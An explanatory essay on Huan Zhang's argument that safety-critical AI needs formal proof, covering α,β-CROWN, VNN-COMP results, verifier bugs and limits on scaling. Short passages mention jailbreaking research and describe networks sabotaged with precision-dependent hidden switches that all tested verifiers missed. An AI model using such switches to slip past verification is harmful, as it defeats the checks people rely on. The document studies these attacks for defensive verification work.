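# Huan Zhang on formal verification as a route to safe AI

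## Zhang's argument that safety-critical AI needs proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it for some programs whose failure would have serious consequences. More recently, researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A neural network gets its behavior from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer, so nobody can check it by reading it.

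Huan Zhang, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), leads the team behind α,β-CROWN, a program that proves properties of neural networks. α,β-CROWN won the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Zhang argues that AI in aircraft, medical devices and similar settings needs proof of how it behaves, because testing cannot give enough assurance. Engineers call a use safety-critical when a failure can kill, injure or do grave damage, though Zhang often says "mission-critical".

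### Proof and testing

Suppose a parking garage charges $2 plus $1.50 an hour for stays of up to ten hours, and the owner wants to be sure that no driver ever pays more than $20. The owner could test the machine on a thousand different stays, or could reason that the charge only rises with time, so the longest stay costs the most, and ten hours cost $17. This reasoning covers every possible stay, including those nobody would think to test.

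The specification is the requirement written in mathematics. It defines which inputs are covered (any stay from zero to ten hours) and what the output must satisfy (a charge of at most $20). A proof of this specification doesn't cover a driver who loses the ticket. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification automatically. It refutes one by producing a counterexample, here a stay that costs more than $20. It may also answer "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, the difficulty is in building a sound verifier that still reaches an answer.

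The garage is easy to check because the charge moves in only one direction, whereas a neural network's output can rise and fall many times between two inputs that both passed a test. Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, slides for a talk in June of that year, explained that a test gives the network's output at one point, while verification must find the range of outputs over a set of infinitely many points. His example was an image classifier that labeled a photograph "bagel" and then, after a change too small to see, "grand piano". Let *f*(*x*) be the margin by which "bagel" beats "piano" on image *x*, and let *S* be the set of all images within some small distance of the original. If the minimum of *f* over *S* is above zero, no change within that distance can make the classifier rank "piano" above "bagel", but if the minimum is below zero,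 at least one such change can.

VNN-COMP's scoring rules heavily penalize unsound results. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. The organizers can easily check a counterexample by running the input through the network, but they have no such quick check for a proof. When two tools disagree, the organizers accept the counterexample if it is valid and otherwise accept the proof, so a false proof can go undetected if no competing tool finds a valid counterexample.

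### What Zhang has said

Zhang's early statements were mild. In the abstract of a fall 2021 talk, *How Can We Trust a Black-box*, he called it "often desirable" to formally verify networks before using them in autonomous driving or aircraft control. He used the same phrase a year later for a guest lecture, *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

Zhang's wording became stronger toward the end of his postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University. In the abstract for a talk at the University of Wisconsin, *Trustworthy AI via Formal Verification and Adversarial Testing*, he wrote that applying deep learning to safety-critical tasks "requires us to formally verify their trustworthiness". The event page gives no year, but the abstract mentions the 2022 competition, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) page *Huan Zhang* gives July 2023 as the end of his time at Carnegie Mellon.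 By October 5, 2023, he was at UIUC, where he gave much the same talk as a *Faculty Spotlight* (2023), with "guarantee" replacing "formally verify" in the abstract.

Zhang gave his fullest account in *Community Perspective*, an interview by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds his AI2050 fellowship. The interview is undated, but the fellowship page, *Huan Zhang*, lists it under 2024. Asked whether everyone working in AI should use formal verification, he said that getting the guarantees is "a very involved process" and that it is "an overkill" for advertising and product recommendations. He called it "essential" for an aircraft or a medical device because of safety needs and regulatory requirements, and added that a lack of verification tools would keep AI out of such systems. For sensitive applications that affect people directly, where the worry may be fairness as much as physical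 safety, he called rigorous guarantees "highly desirable".

In the interview, Zhang also said that the company that makes a car would verify the network before putting it into production, just as a company tests and verifies ordinary software before shipping it. He made the same comparison in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024), a UIUC news story from October 2024, which quoted him as calling verification "especially important" for self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and financial trading. A bad trade rarely injures anyone, so the inclusion of trading suggests that he judges the need for verification by the size of the loss, whether or not lives are at stake.

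Zhang co-wrote two later documents from his group that differ in how strongly they call for proof. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues), a set of slides for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, opens with the problem under the heading "We Need Provably Safe AI" and says without qualification that testing is not enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, May 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, returns to the phrase "highly desirable" in its abstract. The first paragraph of its introduction is firmer, saying that safety-critical deployment "requires guarantees that cannot be obtained through empirical testing alone".

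Zhang consistently claims that passing tests is not enough for safety-critical use, but his wording varies on whether only proof can provide the missing assurance. This variation is not good evidence that he changed his mind, because most of these texts are abstracts and slides written to introduce a method to a particular audience, and the tutorial contains both the weaker and the stronger wording.

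His examples stay with vehicles, aircraft, chemical plants, medicine and the like. A search found no statement by Zhang on superintelligence or extinction risk.

### Attacks and proofs

In the Wisconsin abstract, Zhang called adversarial testing "the complementary problem of disproving" that a system is trustworthy. An adversarial test, or attack, searches for an input on which the network fails. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from an ordinary input and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that most worsens the network's answer, while keeping the total change within a set limit.

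A successful attack is conclusive because it produces a failure that anyone can reproduce, but an unsuccessful one proves little. Zhang pointed out in the 2021 slides that an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, and that stronger attacks later broke many published defenses that had withstood earlier ones.

Zhang's own results from the same talk show how attacks and verification give upper and lower bounds on a network's worst-case accuracy. He had trained a network to read handwritten digits and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified 93.95% of the images correctly under attack, and the verifier proved that 92.98% would stay correct under any change within the limit. The worst-case accuracy lies between those figures. For the remaining images, about 1%, the attack failed but the verifier could not prove that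 every attack would. When he raised the limit to 0.4, the figures were 90.53% and 87.94%, which left about 2.6% undecided. A better attack could lower the upper figure, but no attack within the limit, including those not yet invented, can push accuracy below the lower one.

Zhang studies attacks on AI systems as well as formal verification. His fellowship page lists a 2024 paper on jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that a chatbot does what its makers trained it to refuse. *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs* (Hsieh, 2025), a set of slides on a joint project with Zhang, covers both formal verification of neural networks and attacks and defenses for language models.

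### From "useful" to "needed"

Zhang has not published his case as a formal argument, but his statements fit together as one:

1. Neural networks are opaque and can fail on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Any program of tests tries only some of the possible inputs.
3. In a safety-critical use, one failure on an untried input may be unacceptable, or the possibility of it may block approval.
4. A sound proof covers every input in the stated set.
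5. So safety-critical uses of neural networks need proof.

Few people in the field dispute that networks fail in unexpected places. Neider (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls their defects "notoriously difficult to detect and correct". Johnson (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Formally Verifying Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cites adversarial attacks and accidents involving autonomous and semi-autonomous systems as signs that learned components are hard to make reliable in every scenario. Both are verification researchers with a stake in the conclusion, but the misclassification of a bagel as a piano is easy to reproduce.

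A sound proof covers the whole set by definition, but verifiers are software with bugs of their own, so a given verifier may not be sound. Shi (2025), a frequent co-author of Zhang's, describes work on testing whether verifiers are sound in *Formal verification and verification-aware training for trustworthy AI*. The assurance that a proof gives therefore rests partly on tests, though these are tests of one widely used tool rather than of each network separately.

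The argument is weakest at its conclusion, which follows only if nothing short of proof can deal with untested inputs. Most safety engineering does not rely on proof. Engineers test parts, measure how often they fail, install backups and accept the remaining risk if they judge it small enough. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared hundreds of medical devices that use machine learning. Regulators did not require a formal proof about the network in either case. Zhang's remark that a lack of verification tools would keep AI out of mission-critical systems is too strong if taken literally.

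Regulatory support for proof is also weaker than "requirements" suggests, at least in aviation. SoS-VO's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk abstract, reports that existing certification standards are often insufficient or inapplicable to machine learning, and that formal verification is "emerging as a promising means of compliance", which makes it one option among several. Toolmakers are nonetheless preparing for it. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to check networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, as one step in a project that ends in deployment. Zhang also places verification before deployment.

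Still, arithmetic supports his argument more than the taxis might suggest. If a system runs for *n* hours under realistic conditions without failing, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* per hour. That is good enough for many purposes, but regulators of large airliners expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take some three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers normally get around this with redundancy. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But this calculation assumes that the units fail independently, and two networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same unusual input.

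A failure rate measured in testing applies only to inputs that arrive the way the test inputs did. An attacker searches for the one bad input in a billion instead of drawing at random, so a failure rate of one in a billion offers no protection. A proof that covers every input in a set does protect against the attacker, as long as the attacker stays within that set.

Engineers can also avoid relying on the network by adding a simple conventional controller that monitors its commands and takes over whenever they would carry the machine outside a safe range. If that backup is trustworthy, a proof about the network may add little. This does not work everywhere, because a simple backup may have no independent way to detect the network's errors when the network is the component that recognizes the pedestrian or reads the scan.

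Zhang's argument supports a narrower claim than "safety-critical AI needs proof". The case is strongest where the network is the last line of defense and the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure, or where an attacker may be choosing the inputs. In other safety-critical work, proof is one good form of evidence, better described as "highly desirable" than "essential". Even in the strongest cases, proof cannot fully replace testing, because a road trial can expose a hazard that nobody thought to put in the specification, like the driver with the lost ticket. Zhang's comparison with software is consistent with this, since companies both test and verify software before release.

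## What a proof about a neural network establishes, and how it is found

α,β-CROWN tries to prove statements of one form:

*F*(*x*) > 0 for every *x* in *B*.

Here *x* is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the position and speed of a drone. *B* is a box that sets a lower and upper limit for each number. *F* can be any expression built from operations the program supports, which Li and colleagues say include multiplication, sines and square roots as well as the usual network layers. An engineer can therefore combine a network, the physics of the machine it steers and the desired property in one function, and try to prove that this function stays above zero. The usefulness of the proof depends on the choice of *F* and *B*.

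### Two specifications

Local robustness is the property that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. Suppose a classifier computes a score *f*ᵢ(*x*) for each label *i* and picks the label with the highest score. For an image *x*₀ with correct label *y*, and a limit ε on the change to each pixel, the specification is:

*f*ᵧ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*) > 0 for every other label *i* and every *x* that differs from *x*₀ by at most ε at each pixel.

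This extends the bagel-and-piano margin to all the wrong labels at once. A proof guarantees that no image in the box gets a wrong label. But it covers only one photograph, and proofs for a hundred test photographs guarantee nothing about the next one. The box also leaves out many changes that people consider small. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along every edge, which takes the image far outside the box.

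The tutorial by Li and colleagues is mostly about controllers. A controller π reads the state *x* of a machine and picks an action, and a physical model then gives the next state, *g*(*x*). The engineer wants the machine to settle at a target state *x*\*, such as a steady hover. A Lyapunov function *V* is an energy-like function whose steady decrease proves that it will. In the version for systems that move in discrete steps, the conditions are:

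- *V*(*x*\*) = 0, and *V*(*x*) > 0 at every other state;
- *V*(*g*(*x*)) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, every step removes at least a tenth of the remaining energy, so about 0.5% is left after 50 steps at most. These conditions seldom hold across a whole box. The engineer therefore looks for an energy level ρ such that they hold for all states in *B* with *V*(*x*) < ρ. That region usually has a curved boundary, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so the tutorial restates the problem. For every *x* in *B*, the verifier must show that

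*V*(*x*) ≥ ρ, or else both *V*(*g*(*x*)) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) lies in *B*.

States outside the region satisfy this automatically. From any state inside it, the next state is still in the box and has less energy, so it is also in the region. A machine that starts there stays there and converges to the target. The sample code in the tutorial allows the energy condition to fail by up to 0.000001, because at the target both sides are zero and there is no margin. With κ = 0.1, the proof therefore guarantees that the energy falls to about 0.00001, not to zero.

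The guarantee is about the model *g*, so it may not apply to the real drone if that drone is heavier than the modeled one or its sensors lag. Li and colleagues give a version that tolerates disturbances such as wind up to a stated limit, which somebody has to choose. Proving that the drone converges to its hover also doesn't rule out hitting a wall on the way. To rule that out, the tutorial uses a barrier function to prove that the machine never leaves a set of safe states.

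### Bounding a function with straight lines

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear unit called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Weighted sums are easy to bound, because a linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner. The bend in each ReLU makes the whole network hard to bound.

A function with two ReLUs is enough to show the method:

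*F*(*x*) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* + 0.5), for *x* from −1 to 1.

Its true minimum is 0.1, at *x* = 0, so the property *F*(*x*) > 0 holds.

Interval arithmetic bounds each part separately. ReLU(*x*) is at least 0 and ReLU(*x* + 0.5) is at most 1.5, so *F*(*x*) is at least 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines the lowest value of one ReLU, which occurs only when *x* ≤ 0, with the highest value of the other, which occurs only when *x* = 1, and no *x* satisfies both conditions.

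Bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping *x* in the formula. When the input *z* of a ReLU can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, two straight lines enclose the unit:

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The example adds ReLU(*x*), so a lower bound on *F* needs the lower line, α*x*. It subtracts ReLU(*x* + 0.5), which calls for the upper line. Since *x* + 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 1.5, that line is 0.75(*x* + 1). Substituting both gives

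*F*(*x*) ≥ −0.15 + (2α − 0.75)*x*.

With α = 0 the minimum of the right-hand side is −0.9, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it is −1.4. The best choice is α = 0.375, which makes the coefficient of *x* zero and leaves a bound of −0.15. The α in the program's name refers to this tuning. In a large network, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes together by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search like the one used to train networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one.

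For deeper networks, the program starts at the output and works backward. It replaces each ReLU with a line, substitutes the weighted sum that feeds it, and repeats until only the network's input remains. Li and colleagues say one such pass takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass in training. The program also needs the limits *l* and *u* for every inner unit, which it can get by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

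### Splitting what remains undecided

A lower bound of −0.15 proves nothing either way, because the lines may simply be too loose. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one. Split the example at *x* = 0:

- For *x* from −1 to 0, ReLU(*x*) is exactly 0. The input *x* + 0.5 now reaches only 0.5, so the upper line drops to 0.5(*x* + 1). This gives *F*(*x*) ≥ 0.1 − 0.5*x*, which is at least 0.1.
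- For *x* from 0 to 1, neither ReLU bends, and *F*(*x*) = 0.1 + *x*, which is also at least 0.1.

Both halves are above zero, which completes the proof.

α,β-CROWN usually begins with an attack. If the constant in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the attack could find *F*(0) = −0.1, and the program would return "falsified" without computing any bounds. If the attack fails, the program tries one round of bound propagation and then branch and bound, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It returns "verified" when it has proved every piece. If the method runs out of time first, it returns "unknown", and the property may well be true.

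Halving the input range works well for a controller with a handful of inputs, but an image has thousands of pixels, so for image networks the program splits on ReLU units instead. Each split creates two cases, *z* ≤ 0 and *z* ≥ 0, where *z* is the unit's input, and the unit is exactly linear in both. The images that make *z* negative for a unit deep in the network don't form a box, so the program enforces the split with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case *z* ≤ 0, adding β*z* to *F* cannot raise it, so any lower bound on *F* + β*z* over the whole box is also a lower bound on *F* in that case. The program then tunes β, as it does α, to raise the bound.

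Multipliers alone would not settle the example. In the case *x* ≤ 0 with the old upper line, *F*(*x*) ≥ −0.15 − 0.75*x*, whose minimum over the whole box is −0.9. Adding β*x* with β = 0.75 raises this minimum to −0.15, and no other β raises it further. The best bound in the other case is also −0.15. The obstacle is the upper line for the second ReLU, which still allows *x* + 0.5 to reach 1.5, although it cannot exceed 0.5 when *x* ≤ 0.

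Large networks have the same problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing verifiers computed the limits on inner units once, at the start, because recomputing them after each split took too long. Their 2025 method, Clip-and-Verify, uses the split to tighten those limits. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input the split allows, then re-evaluates the existing linear bounds on the smaller box. In the example, *x* ≤ 0 cuts the box to the range from −1 to 0, and the bound rises to 0.1. On a network with three inner layers, relaxed clipping took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing everything took 10 seconds. "Complete clipping" takes longer and tightens the limits of selected units directly, with a multiplier for each constraint.

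The savings from complete clipping on three competition benchmarks were uneven:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With complete clipping | Time without clipping | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Learned parts of computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

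A 96% cut in subproblems on the controller benchmark saved only 27% of the time, because each remaining subproblem took longer to solve. In the last row, the extra time per subproblem outweighed the saving from having fewer of them, and relaxed clipping was faster, at 1,194 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team's own entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a larger time saving on Lyapunov problems, with both size and running time cut by over 50%.

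Clipping matters most on problems that could not be solved before. Zhou and colleagues tried two stability proofs for a simulated quadrotor drone. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN could not finish either proof in three days. With complete clipping, it finished them in about 22 and 29 hours, working through more than a billion subproblems for each.

### Programming errors

Testing a verifier for bugs requires cases with known answers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues, including Zhang, built such cases in *SoundnessBench* (2024). They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby, then kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find.

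Three of the four verifiers tested (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou) returned "verified" on some of these cases. When splitting on units, α,β-CROWN "proved" ten false properties, all on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace patches of an image by their averages. The fault was in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes its bounds. The code handled only patches that lie edge to edge, and gave wrong bounds without warning for any others. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

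NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because it uses the same library. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. Some verifiers avoid this problem by producing a proof that a separate program can check, but each such scheme works only with the verifier it was built for.

### Rounded arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs can give a false assurance, because most verifiers assume the network computes with exact numbers, while real hardware rounds. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1 in both formats. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used rounding to defeat verifiers, including CROWN, an ancestor of α,β-CROWN.

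Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this sum to build hidden switches into neural networks. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. Others gave outputs that depended on the order of additions, which can vary with the hardware or the number of images it processes together. All eight verifiers tested, including β-CROWN, missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches, although none of the machine set-ups the researchers tried triggered that order switch. Zhang's team does not appear to have published a direct reply.

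These networks are deliberately sabotaged, and only someone who controls the weights can build them. They are a concern for a company that buys a network with a proof attached, and less of a concern for one that trains its own. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both normally trained and sabotaged networks with a different kind of verifier, one that relies on a limit on how fast the network's output can change. On three normally trained image networks, Murray found false proofs only for input changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. The search found none at the usual sizes, such as 0.3. Murray then added a million to every unit in one layer of the digit network and canceled it in the next. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 images with proofs now had counterexamples.

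It is less clear whether α,β-CROWN accounts for rounding in its own calculations. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation methods do, whereas Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot provide some evidence for Murray's reading in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper. They switched off the attacks that normally run first and gave α,β-CROWN nine problems. It reported two properties as proved that other tools refuted, one of them only when running on an ordinary processor. The sample is small, and the test cannot distinguish rounding errors from ordinary bugs. With its competition settings, α,β-CROWN had made no errors on the benchmark these problems came from.

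If rounding can shift the output by at most δ, the natural fix is to prove that *F*(*x*) > δ instead of *F*(*x*) > 0. In the worked example, the margin of 0.1 is about a million times larger than a typical 32-bit rounding error. Murray built a verifier on this principle for simple ReLU networks. In 64-bit arithmetic, the stricter test did not reduce the share of images both classified correctly and proved robust. In 32-bit arithmetic, that share fell from 95.40% to 95.31% for digits, but from 35.95% to 27.52% for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

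More general repairs are still slow. Tsao and Talbot propose a solver that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It made no errors on the nine problems but settled only two of them within five minutes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on the network's actual code. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers, the best solved 162 of 912 tasks.

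VNN-COMP changed its rules for borderline counterexamples in 2026. A counterexample that violates the property only when the organizers allow an output error of 0.0001 still earns points, but Ladner and colleagues no longer let it overturn another tool's proof. This rule only affects scoring, and the deployed network could still violate the property. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification of deployed networks will require strong assumptions about the machine, ideally a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations. Under those assumptions, an engineer would need a new proof after changing the GPU, or perhaps just the number of images it processes at once.

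## Whether verification can scale to frontier models

In his interview with Schmidt Sciences, Zhang said that researchers could once verify only networks with a few hundred neurons, and that better algorithms had raised the limit to millions over five years. He was still working on larger networks, but said that millions of neurons were already enough for practical use, and mentioned collaborations in robotics, control, medicine and aerospace. Frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are thousands of times larger than the networks he described.

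### From hundreds of neurons to millions

Zhang counted neurons, while most published model sizes are given in parameters. A neuron is one unit of the network, such as a ReLU, and usually becomes one variable in the proof. A parameter is a number that training adjusts, mostly a weight on a connection between neurons. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each have 300 neurons and 13,000 parameters. Some layers of image networks can have more neurons than parameters, because they reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. The first layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 1,792 parameters and 3.2 million ReLUs. The whole network has 138 million parameters and about 13.5 million ReLUs.

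The competition results support Zhang's claim for both small and large networks. Kaulen and colleagues recount that when researchers first tried to verify the small ACAS Xu networks, checking some properties took days and other checks never finished. In both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 of these problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds. It also settled all 18 problems on the much larger VGG-16 network in both years.

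VNN-COMP 2025 had 16 benchmarks in its main track and nine in an extended track. Each benchmark's problems generally had to fit into six hours of computing, and α,β-CROWN ran on one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. At the 2026 competition in Lisbon, Ladner and colleagues gave it 2,344.0 out of 2,400.

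The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample, on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
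| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the parameter count suggests, because the benchmark mixes properties that allow a change to only one pixel with properties that allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

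The transformer row matters most for frontier models, because most language models are transformers. The α,β-CROWN team, which built this benchmark, made its transformers small enough to verify. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The team also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to handle. The problems are harder than average, though, because the team left out those that simple bound propagation could prove. Each problem had a time limit of only 100 seconds, so α,β-CROWN might settle more with extra time.

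Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in 2026. That result needs caution because the α,β-CROWN team had removed most problems with a known counterexample, so the benchmark can hardly expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks that year. In 2025, a tool called NNV similarly reported proofs for 190 of 200 properties of larger image networks, which put it first on that benchmark. When the organizers recounted with a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as errors and NNV's score fell to zero.

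Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Storing Kimi K2's parameters at one byte each takes about 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of more than forty of the GPUs that α,β-CROWN used.

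This gap hardly weakens Zhang's own argument, because many safety-critical networks are small. The aerospace company Collins supplied a benchmark of networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. α,β-CROWN settled all 62 problems in that benchmark, and 68 of 69 problems about networks that help run a power grid. MathWorks has offered an interface to α,β-CROWN since its first 2026 release, which also suggests that engineers have a use for proofs at this scale.

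Self-driving cars, one of Zhang's main examples, are a harder case. The team's object-detection benchmark uses a well-known detector with its main part replaced by a much smaller network, and the images are 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN settled 66 of the 72 problems in 2026, but a real car's camera produces far larger images.

### Why size is not the only obstacle

How hard a network is to verify depends only loosely on its size. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, yet five tools settled all 32 problems in 2026. These networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input box into very small pieces. The drone benchmark has only 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved any of its 68 true properties.

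Bounds get looser as a network gets deeper, because each straight-line bound leaves some slack and later layers can enlarge it. If every layer widened the possible range by half, the range would be 2.25 times as wide after two layers and about 37 billion times as wide after sixty. Real networks are less regular, and bound propagation slows the growth by expressing the bounds in terms of the input, but a bound that is slightly loose after three layers may still be useless after sixty.

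Transformers are even harder to verify because of attention, the step that determines how much each part of the input influences each other part. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose both factors equal *x*, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product, *x*², is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the factors separately must allow for −1 times 1, so it gets a lower limit of −1. Attention then takes exponentials of such products, and an uncertainty of 3 in either direction can make the exponential 20 times larger or smaller.

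Many large language models, including Kimi K2, also contain small routers that pick which parts of the network process each piece of text. The α,β-CROWN team faced a simpler version of this when it built a benchmark from database software in which one network's prediction decided which network ran next. The team trained a single larger network to replace this structure because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, it was inconvenient or unsupported for verification. Replacing the routers in a finished language model would be harder.

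Branch and bound can tighten loose bounds, but each split can double the number of cases. Ten undecided ReLUs can produce 1,024 cases, and fifty can produce about a million billion. Good verifiers settle most of these cases in large groups, but each drone proof that Zhou and colleagues completed still took more than a billion subproblems.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way. One of them classified 57.19% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks. α,β-CROWN proved that 35.49% of the photographs were classified correctly and would still be after any change of up to 8/255 per pixel. When changes were limited to 2/255, widening the network raised the share of undecided problems from 6.58% to 14.33%, but widening made no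 difference at 8/255. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing in total.

Text raises another problem, because it has no obvious small region of similar inputs to cover. Slightly darkening every pixel leaves a photograph looking the same, but adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Checking every prompt separately is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 pieces.

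One competition benchmark, safeNLP, works around this for two tasks: recognizing when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and recognizing medical questions. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways that kept its meaning, then used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, keeping 30 per list. A verifier must determine whether a classifier with 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662.

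The proofs cover the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proofs give no protection.

### What the hardness result rules out

Theory sets a worst-case limit on every verifier. It comes from a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three variables such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". Edoardo Manino built a competition benchmark that turns these formulas into neural networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause can become a single ReLU. The clause above can be written as

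1 − ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*).

For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 0 when the clause fails (*a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 0) and 1 otherwise. Further ReLUs rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that no input satisfies every clause, so a counterexample is a solution to the formula, and a proof means that none exists.

A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. This makes verification NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which is still an open question, no method can settle every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

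Some sharper limits relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Those limits are no longer supported, but the NP-hardness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't make large problems easy. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which Anthropic published that month, gives its own refutation, and a running time of that form grows more slowly than any exponential but can still be impractically long.

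But NP-hardness is weak evidence that verification can't scale to frontier models. It means that no fast verifier can handle every network, but the networks people train may not be among the hard ones. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of Manino's problems in both years. Its results on the small transformers are a better reason for doubt, because they show that current methods struggle with the relevant kind of network even at a tiny fraction of the size.

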